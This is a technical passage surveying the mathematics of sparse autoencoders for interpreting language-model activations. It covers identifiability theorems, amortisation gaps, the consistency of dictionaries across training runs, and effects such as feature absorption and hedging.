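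Recovery often succeeds for patterns beyond the limit because cross-talk from randomly chosen features mostly cancels. If each feature is active independently and k are active on average, the cross-talk in one readout typically deviates from its mean by about √(k/d). The bias can remove the mean, so recovery fails only if the cross-talk in at least one of the n readouts deviates by more than about 1/2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for unit-norm tight frames with low enough coherence, recovery succeeds with high probability when k is well below d/log n.

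This is close to the scaling of basis pursuit. Most of the extra width that Garg and colleagues find is therefore needed to handle every pattern, including the rare ones whose cross-talk all has the same sign. A fixed linear map with a threshold works with far less width if we accept occasional errors.

At the size of the GPT-2 dictionaries, though, the explicit bound behind this result is weak. Even if the coherence were as low as the Welch bound, the result would guarantee recovery with 99% probability only when fewer than two features are active on average. At the coherence of random directions, it guarantees nothing. Treating the cross-talk as normally distributed gives a more realistic estimate. With a threshold of 1/2 and 24,576 directions spread evenly in 768 dimensions, ten active features would produce a false detection on about one input in ten. Twenty would produce about 20 false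 detections per input, and forty over 300. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) observes that scaling the activation magnifies the signal and the interference equally, so lengthening it would not help.

Features of text also aren't independent or limited to the values 0 and 1. Related features tend to be active together, and if their directions overlap positively, as the months' directions did in Prieto and colleagues' network, their cross-talk adds up instead of cancelling. The cross-talk from a strong feature can also be larger than a weak feature's entire signal. The random-pattern result is therefore probably optimistic about language models.

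### The cost of a single encoder pass

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is also a fixed linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes it as *amortised* sparse coding, in which one learned function replaces a separate optimisation for each activation. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the *amortisation gap*. It is zero only if the encoder finds the best sparse code for every activation, which requires a flexible enough architecture and successful training.

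O'Neill and colleagues prove that a linear map followed by a ReLU can't have a zero gap if it must handle all k-sparse codes, with k at least 2 and n greater than d. Suppose such an encoder returns the correct values whenever feature 1 or feature 2 is active alone. When both are active, linearity adds the cross-talk from feature 2 to the readout of feature 1. That readout was already correct without the cross-talk, so the cross-talk must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so VᵀW is zero off the diagonal and must have rank n. This is impossible because its rank is at most d, which is less than n.

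The theorem is about recovering exact values for every sparse code, so it does not rule out ReLU readouts that identify the active features but get their values wrong, as in the three-direction example. O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier work proved approximate recovery for most codes from a given distribution, and that multi-step encoders can avoid the limitation.

The same argument limits a result by Song and co-authors that Wang and colleagues cite. According to that result, a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the k largest latents and reconstructs perfectly satisfies a round-trip condition, meaning that its encoder returns every k-sparse code unchanged. Two such codes then cannot share an activation, so the spark is above 2k. But when k is at least 2 and n exceeds d, an encoder that applies a linear map and keeps the largest entries can't return every k-sparse code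 unchanged, because the cross-talk between each pair would again have to be zero.

O'Neill and colleagues tested several methods on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time, and gave each method the true directions. Encoders with a hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true codes was nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder's. The best method started from the standard encoder's output and then optimised the code for each input. Encoders with a hidden layer also outperformed the standard encoder in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where the encoders learned from the true codes.

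The results on GPT-2 small were less clear. The autoencoder with a hidden layer in its encoder had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the standard one, 0.055 against 0.061, and used fewer active latents. Its latents were also easier to interpret. GPT-4o described each sampled latent, and a second instance used the description to predict which examples would activate it. The median score was 0.83 for the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 for the standard one. An iterative sparse-coding method also scored about 0.6. It had the highest reconstruction error, 0.070, but used only about 19 non-negligible latents per input. Because O'Neill and colleagues did not optimise this method for the experiment's scale, and each method learned its own dictionary, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoder.

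Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an encoder that refines its code in five steps. On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, it lowered the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of the same size, the error fell only from 0.179 to 0.148. Using a single encoder pass clearly caused most of the error on the synthetic data, but most of the error on real activations probably has other causes, such as structure that a sparse sum of 4,096 directions does not capture.

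### Equal reconstructions with different active features

A better encoder can't help if the dictionary itself allows several sparse codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries for which any continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. The proof uses two pairs of directions in one plane. With k = 2, for example, the pairs could be

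(1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1)/√5, (1, 2)/√5.

Each pair is a basis of the plane, so an encoder can write every activation with either one. The activation (1, 1) has coefficients 1 and 1 in the first pair and √5/3 and √5/3 in the second. All four coefficients are positive, so requiring nonnegative coefficients doesn't rule out either pair.

This dictionary fails the spark condition. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so its spark is at most 3, but unique two-sparse codes require a spark of at least 5. The theorem therefore shows only that some overcomplete dictionaries have this problem. Nelson and colleagues describe the underlying fact as well known in sparse coding. In practice, two research teams could have identical directions and still disagree about which features are active.

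To find out whether a trained dictionary avoids this problem, Nelson and colleagues propose an *approximate restricted isometry property*, which applies only to groups of directions that the data produce, rather than to every group of 2k directions. For two independent inputs, the isometry inequality must hold for all coefficient vectors on the union of their sets of active latents. The union is necessary because the difference between two codes can involve the active latents of both. The condition rules out confusion between patterns that occur in the data, but it doesn't cover combinations absent from the data, including any that steering might create.

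The isometry inequality holds for a combined set of s unit directions when all eigenvalues of their Gram matrix lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. In practice, they compute the mean squared distance of these eigenvalues from 1. This score equals the total squared overlap between different directions, counting each pair twice, divided by s. For two of the directions at 120°, the eigenvalues are 1/2 and 3/2, so the score is 1/4. To save computation, they replace the combined set with the 2k latents whose values, positive or negative, are largest before the encoder sets the rest to zero.

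On Pythia-160M, with 40 active latents, adding a penalty on this score lowered it from 0.183 to 0.114. Sets of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10, so the penalised dictionary is close to random by this measure. But if the 80 directions were linearly dependent, one eigenvalue would be 0, and because the score is an average, that eigenvalue would add only 1/80, or 0.0125. A set could therefore score 0.114 and still fail the isometry condition completely.

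Nelson and colleagues also prove that if two sparse autoencoders satisfy the actual condition, and their codes are varied enough, their codes and dictionaries nearly agree up to order and sign. They strengthened the assumption about variety after an attempt to formalise the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, showed that the original was too weak. The remaining difference between the two autoencoders shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, but the errors on Pythia-160M were far from zero. For activations of length 1, a squared error of 0.148 is an error of length 0.38. Even with a fixed dictionary and δ = 0, the isometry bound would then allow two codes to differ by 0.77.

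## Can unknown feature directions be identified from activations?

The conditions for unique coefficients apply when the directions are known. In a trained network the directions are unknown too, and estimating them and the coefficients from the same activations is harder, even when the directions are linearly independent.

### A basis does not identify itself

Collect N activations as the columns of a matrix H, and their coefficients as the columns of X, so that H = WX. For any invertible n-by-n matrix M,

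WX = (WM)(M⁻¹X).

The columns of WM are a different set of directions, and M⁻¹X holds their coefficients. The product of the two matrices is still WX. If the columns of W form a basis, so do the columns of WM, and every other basis of the space can be written this way. For example, the activation (3, 1) has coefficients 3 and 1 along the coordinate axes, and 2√2 and −√2 in the basis rotated by 45°. Every activation has exactly one set of coefficients in a given basis, but the activations alone don't determine which basis to use.

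This ambiguity is harmless when M only reorders or rescales the directions. Giving every direction length 1 fixes the scale except for the sign, and requiring nonnegative coefficients fixes the sign. The aim is therefore to make W unique up to order, sign and scale.

More data alone doesn't identify the feature directions. If the coefficients are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, rotating the coefficient vectors leaves their distribution unchanged, so even infinitely many activations fit every rotated version of W equally well. Training a linear autoencoder doesn't solve this, because, as Wang and colleagues note, its reconstruction loss determines the subspace the dictionary spans but determines the dictionary only up to an invertible transformation.

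Principal component analysis does return one basis, because it requires orthogonal directions ordered by variance. If the 60° pair are the directions of two uncorrelated features with equal variance, the principal components lie along the line halfway between them and the line perpendicular to it, so neither component is a feature direction.

Sparsity can select the right basis. If only one of two features is active at a time, the activations lie on two lines through the origin, which run along the feature directions. Any other basis needs two coefficients for the activations on at least one of the lines. If both features are always active, the activations don't lie on these lines, so the feature directions can't be found this way.

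### Finding a sparse basis

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, prove that sparsity is enough to identify the directions when they form a basis and there is no noise. In their model, each coefficient is independently nonzero with the same small probability, and nonzero values are drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero. When N is of order n log n, W is with high probability the only basis, up to reordering and rescaling, that represents the data with so few nonzero coefficients.

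The proof uses the rows of X, each of which lists one feature's values across all inputs. Because W is invertible, every row of X is a weighted sum of the rows of H, and so is every row of coefficients in another basis. Each feature in that other basis is therefore a weighted sum of true features. If each true feature is active on 1% of inputs, a sum of two is active on about 2%, because the two are rarely active together. This makes the true features the sparsest rows that can be formed from the rows of H.

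The number of activations needed is close to the minimum, since no method can recover a direction that never appears in them. For 768 features with about eight active at a time, n log n is about 5,100, leaving out an unknown constant factor. An earlier guarantee required k + 1 activations for each possible set of k active features, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ in total.

Spielman and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that searches for sparse rows by solving a series of linear programs. They prove that it works when the average number of active features is at most of order √n and N is at least of order n² log² n. For 768 features, this bound on N is about 26 million, again ignoring the constant. Algorithms of this type fail with high probability once the number of active features reaches order √(n log n). The sparse basis can still be unique at that point, so a failed search does not mean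 that the data are ambiguous.

The row argument fails when n exceeds d. If every row of X were a weighted sum of the rows of H, the weights would form a linear readout that recovers all n features exactly, which is impossible when the features vary independently. An overcomplete dictionary also allows more alternatives, because it leaves at least n − d dimensions of choice in the coefficients of each activation separately, whereas a basis fixes them. A proof that W is unique must therefore rule out every other dictionary combined with every sparse code it allows.

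### Isolating directions by intersecting subspaces

When k features are active, the activation lies in the k-dimensional subspace that their directions span. If k is 2, the data lie on planes, and a feature that never occurs alone never produces an activation along its own direction. We can still find that direction from where the planes meet.

Suppose a model has five feature directions in four dimensions: the four coordinate axes and w₅ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. Activations with only features 1 and 5 active lie on one plane, and those with only features 2 and 5 active lie on another. These planes meet only along the line through w₅. The plane for features 1 and 2 and the plane for features 3 and 5 meet only at the origin, because they share no feature.

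This is reliable when the spark is greater than 2k, because the subspaces of two sets of k features then intersect exactly in the span of the features they share. The five directions have spark 5, which is enough for k = 2, but four directions in three dimensions have spark at most 4, which is not. For example, if the four directions are the three axes and (1, 1, 1)/√3, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 3 and 4 along (1, 1, 0), which is not the direction of any feature.

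Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved the first general uniqueness theorem that later work builds on. As Hillar and Sommer (2011) describe it in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, the theorem requires every set of k features to occur together in at least k + 1 activations, with coefficient vectors in general position (free of accidental dependences). Any rival dictionary must also meet the spark condition, and its coefficient vectors must be as varied as the true ones.

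It takes k + 1 activations to show that the same features produced them, because any k activations lie in some k-dimensional subspace, whichever features are active. If k + 1 activations lie in one k-dimensional subspace, and the coefficients are in general position, they must share their active features.

Hillar and Sommer remove the conditions on the rival. It may be any dictionary with n directions, as long as it rebuilds every activation with at most k of them. Their proof has two steps:

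- If enough activations share one set of active features, some of them must also share an active set in the rival code, because the rival has only finitely many sets to use. The two sets of directions then span the same subspace.
- Once every k-dimensional subspace has a match in the rival dictionary, intersecting pairs of them matches the (k − 1)-dimensional subspaces. Repeating this eventually leaves single lines, so each direction of W matches one rival direction.

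For a given W that meets the spark condition, k + 1 random coefficient vectors for each set of k features are enough with probability 1. In a stronger version, one fixed collection of coefficient vectors works for every such W, but its size is k times the square of the number of sets. With 16 features and 3 active, as in the synthetic data of O'Neill and colleagues, there are 560 sets, so the two results require 2,240 and 940,800 activations. With 24,576 features and 14 active, even the smaller number is about 5 × 10⁵¹.

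No one could collect that much data. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with far less, and they do not know how far their bounds can be lowered. The bounds also do not show whether a training algorithm will find the unique dictionary.

### How varied must the active sets be?

Nelson and colleagues need far fewer combinations, but they compare two sparse autoencoders that both meet their assumptions. They call a type of autoencoder *nearly identifiable* if independently trained copies, given unlimited data, have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same code for almost every input. The comparison allows reordering the latents and flipping their signs. The definition doesn't limit how large the remaining differences can be, so it is informative only with the bounds in their theorem.

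Let S and S′ be the sets of active latents on two independently drawn inputs. The *richness* assumption requires, for every pair of latents i and j, that

- S and S′ sometimes have only i in common, and
- i is sometimes in S and j in S′ when the two sets have nothing in common.

The first condition isolates a direction by intersection, as in the example with planes. The second ensures that the data separate i from j.

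A small number of combinations can satisfy both conditions. For example, 1,600 features could form a 40-by-40 grid in which the active set is always one complete row or column. Each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column. Any two features lie in different rows or different columns, and those two rows or columns are disjoint. These 80 combinations are therefore enough, whereas Hillar and Sommer's theorem would require all of the roughly 10⁸⁰ sets of 40 features.

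Richness still excludes something common in language. Nelson and colleagues explain the assumption as meaning that no two latents always occur together, but it also fails if one feature merely implies another. If "French text" never occurs without "text in a Romance language", any two inputs with the first feature share the second as well. The ambiguity is real, because for any number t

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = x₁(w₁ + tw₂) + (x₂ − tx₁)w₂.

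Here feature 1 is "French text" and feature 2 is "text in a Romance language", so every input with feature 1 also has feature 2. Replacing w₁ with w₁ + tw₂ doesn't affect inputs with only feature 2, and inputs with both still need at most two coefficients. This means w₂ can be identified from the data, but w₁ can move towards or away from w₂. When t is negative, the new coefficients are nonnegative whenever the old ones are.

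Besides richness, the theorem requires both dictionaries to satisfy the approximate isometry condition. The coefficients of inputs that share an active set must fill some region of k-dimensional space, and the reconstruction error must be below a stated limit on every input.

For activations of length 1 with 40 active latents, the theorem requires the error to have length less than about 0.007, or a squared error below 0.00005, even with a perfect isometry and the most varied coefficients possible. Nelson and colleagues' lowest average squared error on Pythia-160M was about 3,000 times larger. The theorem's constants come from a worst-case proof, so agreement may well hold at larger errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for any language-model autoencoder in the paper.

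| Theorem | Size of dictionary | Combinations that must occur | Conditions on the rival | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | n = d | Random, with features independent | Features active as rarely | Exact |
| Aharon and colleagues | n > d allowed | Every set of k | Spark condition and equally varied codes | Exact |
| Hillar and Sommer | n > d allowed | Every set of k | n directions, at most k active | Exact |
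| Nelson and colleagues | n > d allowed | Enough to isolate each feature | Same assumptions as the first dictionary | Very small error |

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose features 1 and 2 have orthogonal directions, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and are active on exactly the same inputs. If both have the value 1 whenever they are active, their combined contribution to the activation is (1, 1). Any two vectors that add up to (1, 1) reconstruct this contribution perfectly, and so does a single latent in that direction. The single latent is also sparser, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty than the two true features.

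Letting the values vary doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each value ranges independently between 1 and 2, so the activations fill a square. The directions

(2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5

rebuild every point in that square with two nonnegative coefficients. Reconstruction error and the number of active latents are the same as for the true directions. The sum of the coefficients is √5/3 times the true sum, or about 25% lower, for every activation. An autoencoder trained with a penalty on that sum would therefore have a lower loss with the wrong directions, however much data it received.

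Other active features don't help tell the true directions from the wrong ones, because features 1 and 2 enter every activation through the same plane. An input with only feature 1 active would, because its activation (1, 0) lies outside the region between the two wrong directions, so combining them to produce it requires a negative coefficient. Without such inputs, a researcher needs information from outside the activations, such as labels or an experiment that changes one feature alone.

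This case is also a counterexample to a theorem in Wang and colleagues. They train an *ordered* sparse autoencoder, whose loss also measures how well each initial segment of the dictionary reconstructs the activation. According to their theorem, every optimum of this loss recovers the true directions if the spark condition holds, even if the active sets don't vary. But if both features always have the value 1, a first latent along (1, 1) reconstructs every activation alone. The true directions have a higher loss because neither can reconstruct (1, 1) by itself. The theorem therefore also needs to assume that the active sets vary.

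### What the training loss recovers

Minimising the training loss can give the wrong answer even when two features sometimes occur separately. In this example, the directions are still orthogonal, and each feature has the value 1 when active. Each occurs alone with probability a, and the two occur together with probability c. The autoencoder minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of its nonnegative coefficients.

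Now tilt both learned directions towards each other by a small angle θ. When both features are active, each tilted direction also supplies part of the other, so smaller coefficients are enough and the penalty falls by about 2λθ. When only one is active, its tilted direction points slightly wrong and the squared error rises by about θ². The expected loss changes by about

2aθ² − 2λcθ,

which is lowest at θ = λc/(2a). The true directions are not the optimum unless the features never occur together.

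The size of the error depends on how often the features occur together. With λ = 0.1, the best tilt is about 3° if the features occur together as often as each occurs alone, and about 0.03° if they are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs. Sparse, independent features therefore cause almost no error in this example. The error could be much larger for features that usually occur together in text, and collecting more text would not remove it.

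A hard limit on the number of active latents avoids this bias, because the true dictionary has zero loss if the limit is at least k. But if the limit is too high, other dictionaries also have zero loss. For example, if only one of two features is active at a time and the autoencoder may use two latents, every basis of the plane they span has zero loss. The theorems assume that the researcher knows both k and the number of directions, but nobody knows both for a language model.

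Even if the true dictionary is the only optimum, training may not reach it. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) propose a training algorithm and prove that it recovers all the feature directions when their statistical model and further conditions hold. In the model, each activation is a sparse sum of feature directions with nonnegative coefficients, and there may be more directions than dimensions. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often the latent is active and to keep it from becoming permanently inactive, without adding a sparsity penalty to the loss.

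The guarantee concerns the directions, so it is compatible with O'Neill and colleagues' proof that a linear map and a ReLU cannot recover every sparse code exactly. Chen and colleagues developed a modified version, Group Bias Adaptation, for language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and report that it learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with. This consistency does not establish that the features are the model's own, because there is no list of a language model's true directions to check them against, and nobody has shown that its activations follow the statistical model the guarantee assumes.

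### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

If every training run recovers the true directions, the runs must agree with one another. When two runs give directions 40° apart for the same feature, at least one of those directions is off by 20° or more. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering a ground truth, and they do not claim that their autoencoders recover one.

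Finding the same directions in separate runs doesn't show that they are the feature directions. Principal component analysis gives the same answer on every run, yet in the 60° example it finds neither feature. Two autoencoders that reach the optimum of the penalised loss above would learn the same tilted directions. In both cases the runs match because they use the same rule, and that rule does not pick out the features.

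Wang and colleagues measured both quantities on synthetic data with 100 random directions in 80 dimensions and five features active at a time. They compared standard autoencoders with their ordered version and with *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which train several nested parts of the dictionary to rebuild the activation. Each score is the average cosine between matched directions in the two dictionaries, so 1 means perfect agreement.

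| Autoencoder | Between runs | With the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

The standard autoencoder was more consistent across runs than either Matryoshka version, but its directions were no closer to the true ones. If two runs had unrelated errors, the cosine between their versions of a direction would be roughly the product of their cosines with the true direction, and so no higher than either. This held only for the ordered autoencoder. In the other three cases, the two runs' directions were closer to each other than to the true ones, which suggests that the runs had some errors in common. This test is rough because directions were matched separately for each comparison.

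Random directions meet the spark condition with high probability, so the poor scores probably result from too little data or unsuccessful training. The experiment used 100,000 samples, while Hillar and Sommer's theorem for random coefficients would require about 450 million. The ordered autoencoder also had an advantage, because its theory assumes that features can be ordered by frequency, and the synthetic features differed in frequency.

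Under all of these uniqueness theorems, two descriptions of the same data must be exactly or nearly the same if both meet the assumptions. The theorems therefore guarantee recovery of the true features only if those features meet the assumptions, such as being sparse and occurring in sufficiently varied combinations. Trained autoencoders can meet every assumption and agree perfectly with each other even when the network's features don't meet the assumptions. In the always-together example with both values equal to 1, the merged latent is sparse and easy to reproduce, but the true pair fails the richness assumption.

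Comparison with a known reference provides better evidence. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that compressed 16-by-16 image patches to half their dimensions with a random matrix and then learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed data. The learned directions looked random. But when the researchers correlated the sparse codes with the original patches, they obtained the same striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. The compression had preserved the codes, though nobody could have told this from the directions alone.

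Hillar and Sommer also cite work that applied sparse dictionary learning to electrical recordings from the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. Each component it found was active in a particular part of the rat's environment, and together the components tracked the rat's position. Researchers could check the components against the rat's location, which is a stronger test than comparing one training run with another.

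## How consistent are the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn?

Two sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on the same language model activations, but from different random initial weights, learn only some of the same feature directions. The directions therefore depend on the initial weights as well as on the activations and the training procedure. Published estimates of the overlap between runs vary widely.

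### Retraining with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed for the initial weights. Both autoencoders had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing up their latents. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it separately on the encoder directions and on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

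A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so the rule is fairly loose, but 0.7 is still far above chance. With two sets of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, a direction in one set typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with its closest match in the other.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders. About 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other runs, only about 1% would have had none. Some latents must therefore be much harder to reproduce than others.

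Latents that fire often tend to reappear in other runs, and the rarest mostly turn up in a single run, though there are many exceptions. Unshared latents are harder to interpret on average, but some have clear meanings. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary could wrongly conclude that the layer does not represent these abbreviated country names.

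Shared initial weights can make dictionaries look more reproducible than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind researchers that every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect this explains why another group succeeded in matching latents across adjacent layers.

### Why other experiments report more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, three times per configuration, and paired the decoder directions with the Hungarian algorithm. They measured consistency as the mean absolute cosine over all pairs. *TopK* autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latents on each input, scored highest, at 0.82. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, TopK scored 0.79.

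The 0.82 figure is a mean cosine, which measures something different from the fraction of pairs above a threshold, so it doesn't mean that 82% of features are shared. If 60% of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other 40% have a cosine of 0.5, the mean is 0.8 but the shared fraction is 60%. If every pair has a cosine of 0.69, which is below the threshold, the mean is 0.69 but the shared fraction is zero. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to agree, whereas Song and colleagues look only at the decoder.

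The training settings differ too. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each type of autoencoder and reported the one with the highest consistency, which for TopK on Pythia-160M was k = 20. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of latents or k rises, so a smaller dictionary with a small k should score well. They also found that longer training increases overlap, which should have favored their runs because they used far more data. In one of their comparisons, the average cosine was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in both pairings and 0.33 for the rest, so the mean over all latents was below Song and colleagues' 0.82. The settings therefore probably account for part of the gap, along with the rule.

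The two papers' results also differ on which type of autoencoder is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the latents overlapped more between seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found that the standard ReLU autoencoder had the lowest scores on both models, 0.47 and 0.57. One likely reason is that their mean includes every latent, and many of the standard autoencoder's latents almost never fired.

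Rare latents lower the TopK score as well. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the rarest group of latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had a mean cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. Training used 500 million tokens, so a latent in the rarest group fired at most about 1,200 times during training, while one in the most common group fired more than 13 million times.

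Cosine similarity tracks meaning to some extent. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in each pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosine similarities above 0.58 averaged 8.3, compared with 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

Their synthetic experiments show why learned dictionaries can differ between runs even when they recover the true directions. With 80 true directions and 160 latents, the dictionaries matched the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.95 but matched each other with a mean cosine of only 0.77. Each run had 80 latents left over after covering the true directions, and different runs used them differently. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60, respectively.

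Scores from small synthetic tests should be compared with the score expected by chance. In another test, with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, TopK scored 0.97 against the true directions and the standard autoencoder scored 0.63. Two unrelated random sets of that size would score roughly 0.6, so the standard autoencoder had recovered almost nothing. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the chance score is only about 0.14 for dictionaries of the size Song and colleagues used.

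### Smaller and larger dictionaries

Changing an autoencoder's width alters its dictionary more systematically than changing its seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They used a method called *stitching*, in which they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the effect on the reconstruction error.

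If the error falls, the new latent has added something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the latent duplicates something the smaller dictionary already represents, and should replace an old latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified latents by decoder cosine similarity instead. They called a latent *novel* if its highest similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise. Adding a novel latent usually lowered the error.

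In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosine similarities with it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 on inputs where this latent is active, while the larger dictionary's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

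Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, but an incomplete dictionary can still span the space. The smallest dictionary has 768 directions in a 768-dimensional layer, so if they are independent, they form a basis and can rebuild every activation exactly. But the coefficients needed to do this would generally be neither sparse nor nonnegative, and the autoencoder uses only about 35 latents per input.

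Reconstruction latents often result from *splitting*, in which one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as plain characters) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Both dictionaries are valid descriptions of the same inputs at different levels of detail.

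Some latents in larger dictionaries instead resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Representing a blue square takes two active latents in a dictionary of six, with one for each colour and one for each shape, but only one in a dictionary of nine, with one for each combination.

If the six colour and shape directions in this example are orthonormal, and each combined latent is a unit vector along the sum of its colour and shape directions, then coding a blue square as blue plus square takes two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2. The combined latent codes it alone with a coefficient of √2. The combined code is therefore better both under a limit on the number of active latents and under a penalty on the sum of their coefficients.

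The six original directions are independent, but the nine combined ones span only five dimensions and must be dependent. The smallest dependent groups have four members, because

blue square + red circle = blue circle + red square.

If an input contains two objects, the activation no longer shows which colour belongs to which shape, and each possible pairing uses two combined latents. The autoencoder created the linear dependence among these nine latents by combining independent features, but a researcher who found them might conclude that the layer stores nine features in five dimensions.

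To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

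Linear dependence guarantees that some latents in any overcomplete dictionary can be written as weighted sums of others, but it does not guarantee that a few terms will be enough. The meta-SAE used only a few directions per latent and explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, while the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%. Because 45% of the variance remains unexplained, we should be wary of treating these parts as a complete account of a latent.

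### Absorption of a general feature

Composition joins features that can each occur without the other. When one feature implies another, a sparse dictionary's latent for the general feature can fail to activate where it should, an effect Chanin and co-authors named *absorption*. In their example, summarised by Paulo and Belrose, a latent for "starts with the letter L" can stay inactive on the word "lion" because a more specific latent for that word is active.

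Let the general feature "starts with L" have direction (1, 0) and the specific feature "lion" have direction (0, 1). Other words starting with L give the activation (1, 0), and "lion" gives (1, 1). The table compares the intended dictionary with one in which the second latent points along (1, 1)/√2.

| Dictionary | Code for other L words | Code for "lion" | Active latents on "lion" | Sum of coefficients on "lion" |
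|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | 1 | √2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, and the second is sparser whenever "lion" occurs. An ordinary ReLU encoder with directions (1, −1) and (0, √2) can produce the second dictionary's codes. The first latent is 0 on "lion" and 1 on other L words, while the second is √2 on "lion" and 0 on other L words. The first latent's decoder direction is still correct, so comparing decoder directions with the true feature directions would not reveal that this latent is inactive on "lion".

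As with "French text" and "text in a Romance language", the specific direction can include any multiple of the general one without affecting the reconstruction. Sparsity selects the multiple that makes the general latent's coefficient zero. A TopK autoencoder limited to one latent here could rebuild "lion" only with the second dictionary, but if it can use two latents, both dictionaries have zero loss.

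Absorption distorts what a latent means, but it doesn't necessarily make training unstable, because two runs with the same loss can absorb the same features. Paulo and Belrose doubt that it causes most of the disagreement between seeds. Previous work found more absorption with fewer active latents and with longer training, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiments both changes increased the overlap between runs. They also found no absorption in their autoencoders, though the available test was designed mostly for residual-stream dictionaries.

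### Too few latents or the wrong sparsity

A dictionary that is too narrow produces a different error, which researchers call *hedging*. When a feature has no latent of its own, another feature's latent can reduce the reconstruction error by tilting towards it, provided that the two features tend to occur together.

Suppose the L example has only one latent, with no sparsity penalty. The general feature occurs alone with probability a, the specific feature alone with probability b, and both together with probability c. If the latent's coefficient is the activation's inner product with its direction, the squared error is lowest when the latent makes an angle θ with the general direction, where

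tan 2θ = 2c/(a − b)

for a greater than b. With c = 0 there is no tilt. If the general feature is active on 10% of inputs, and the specific one accompanies it on a tenth of those, the tilt is about 6°. If the specific feature accompanies it half the time, the tilt is about 32°.

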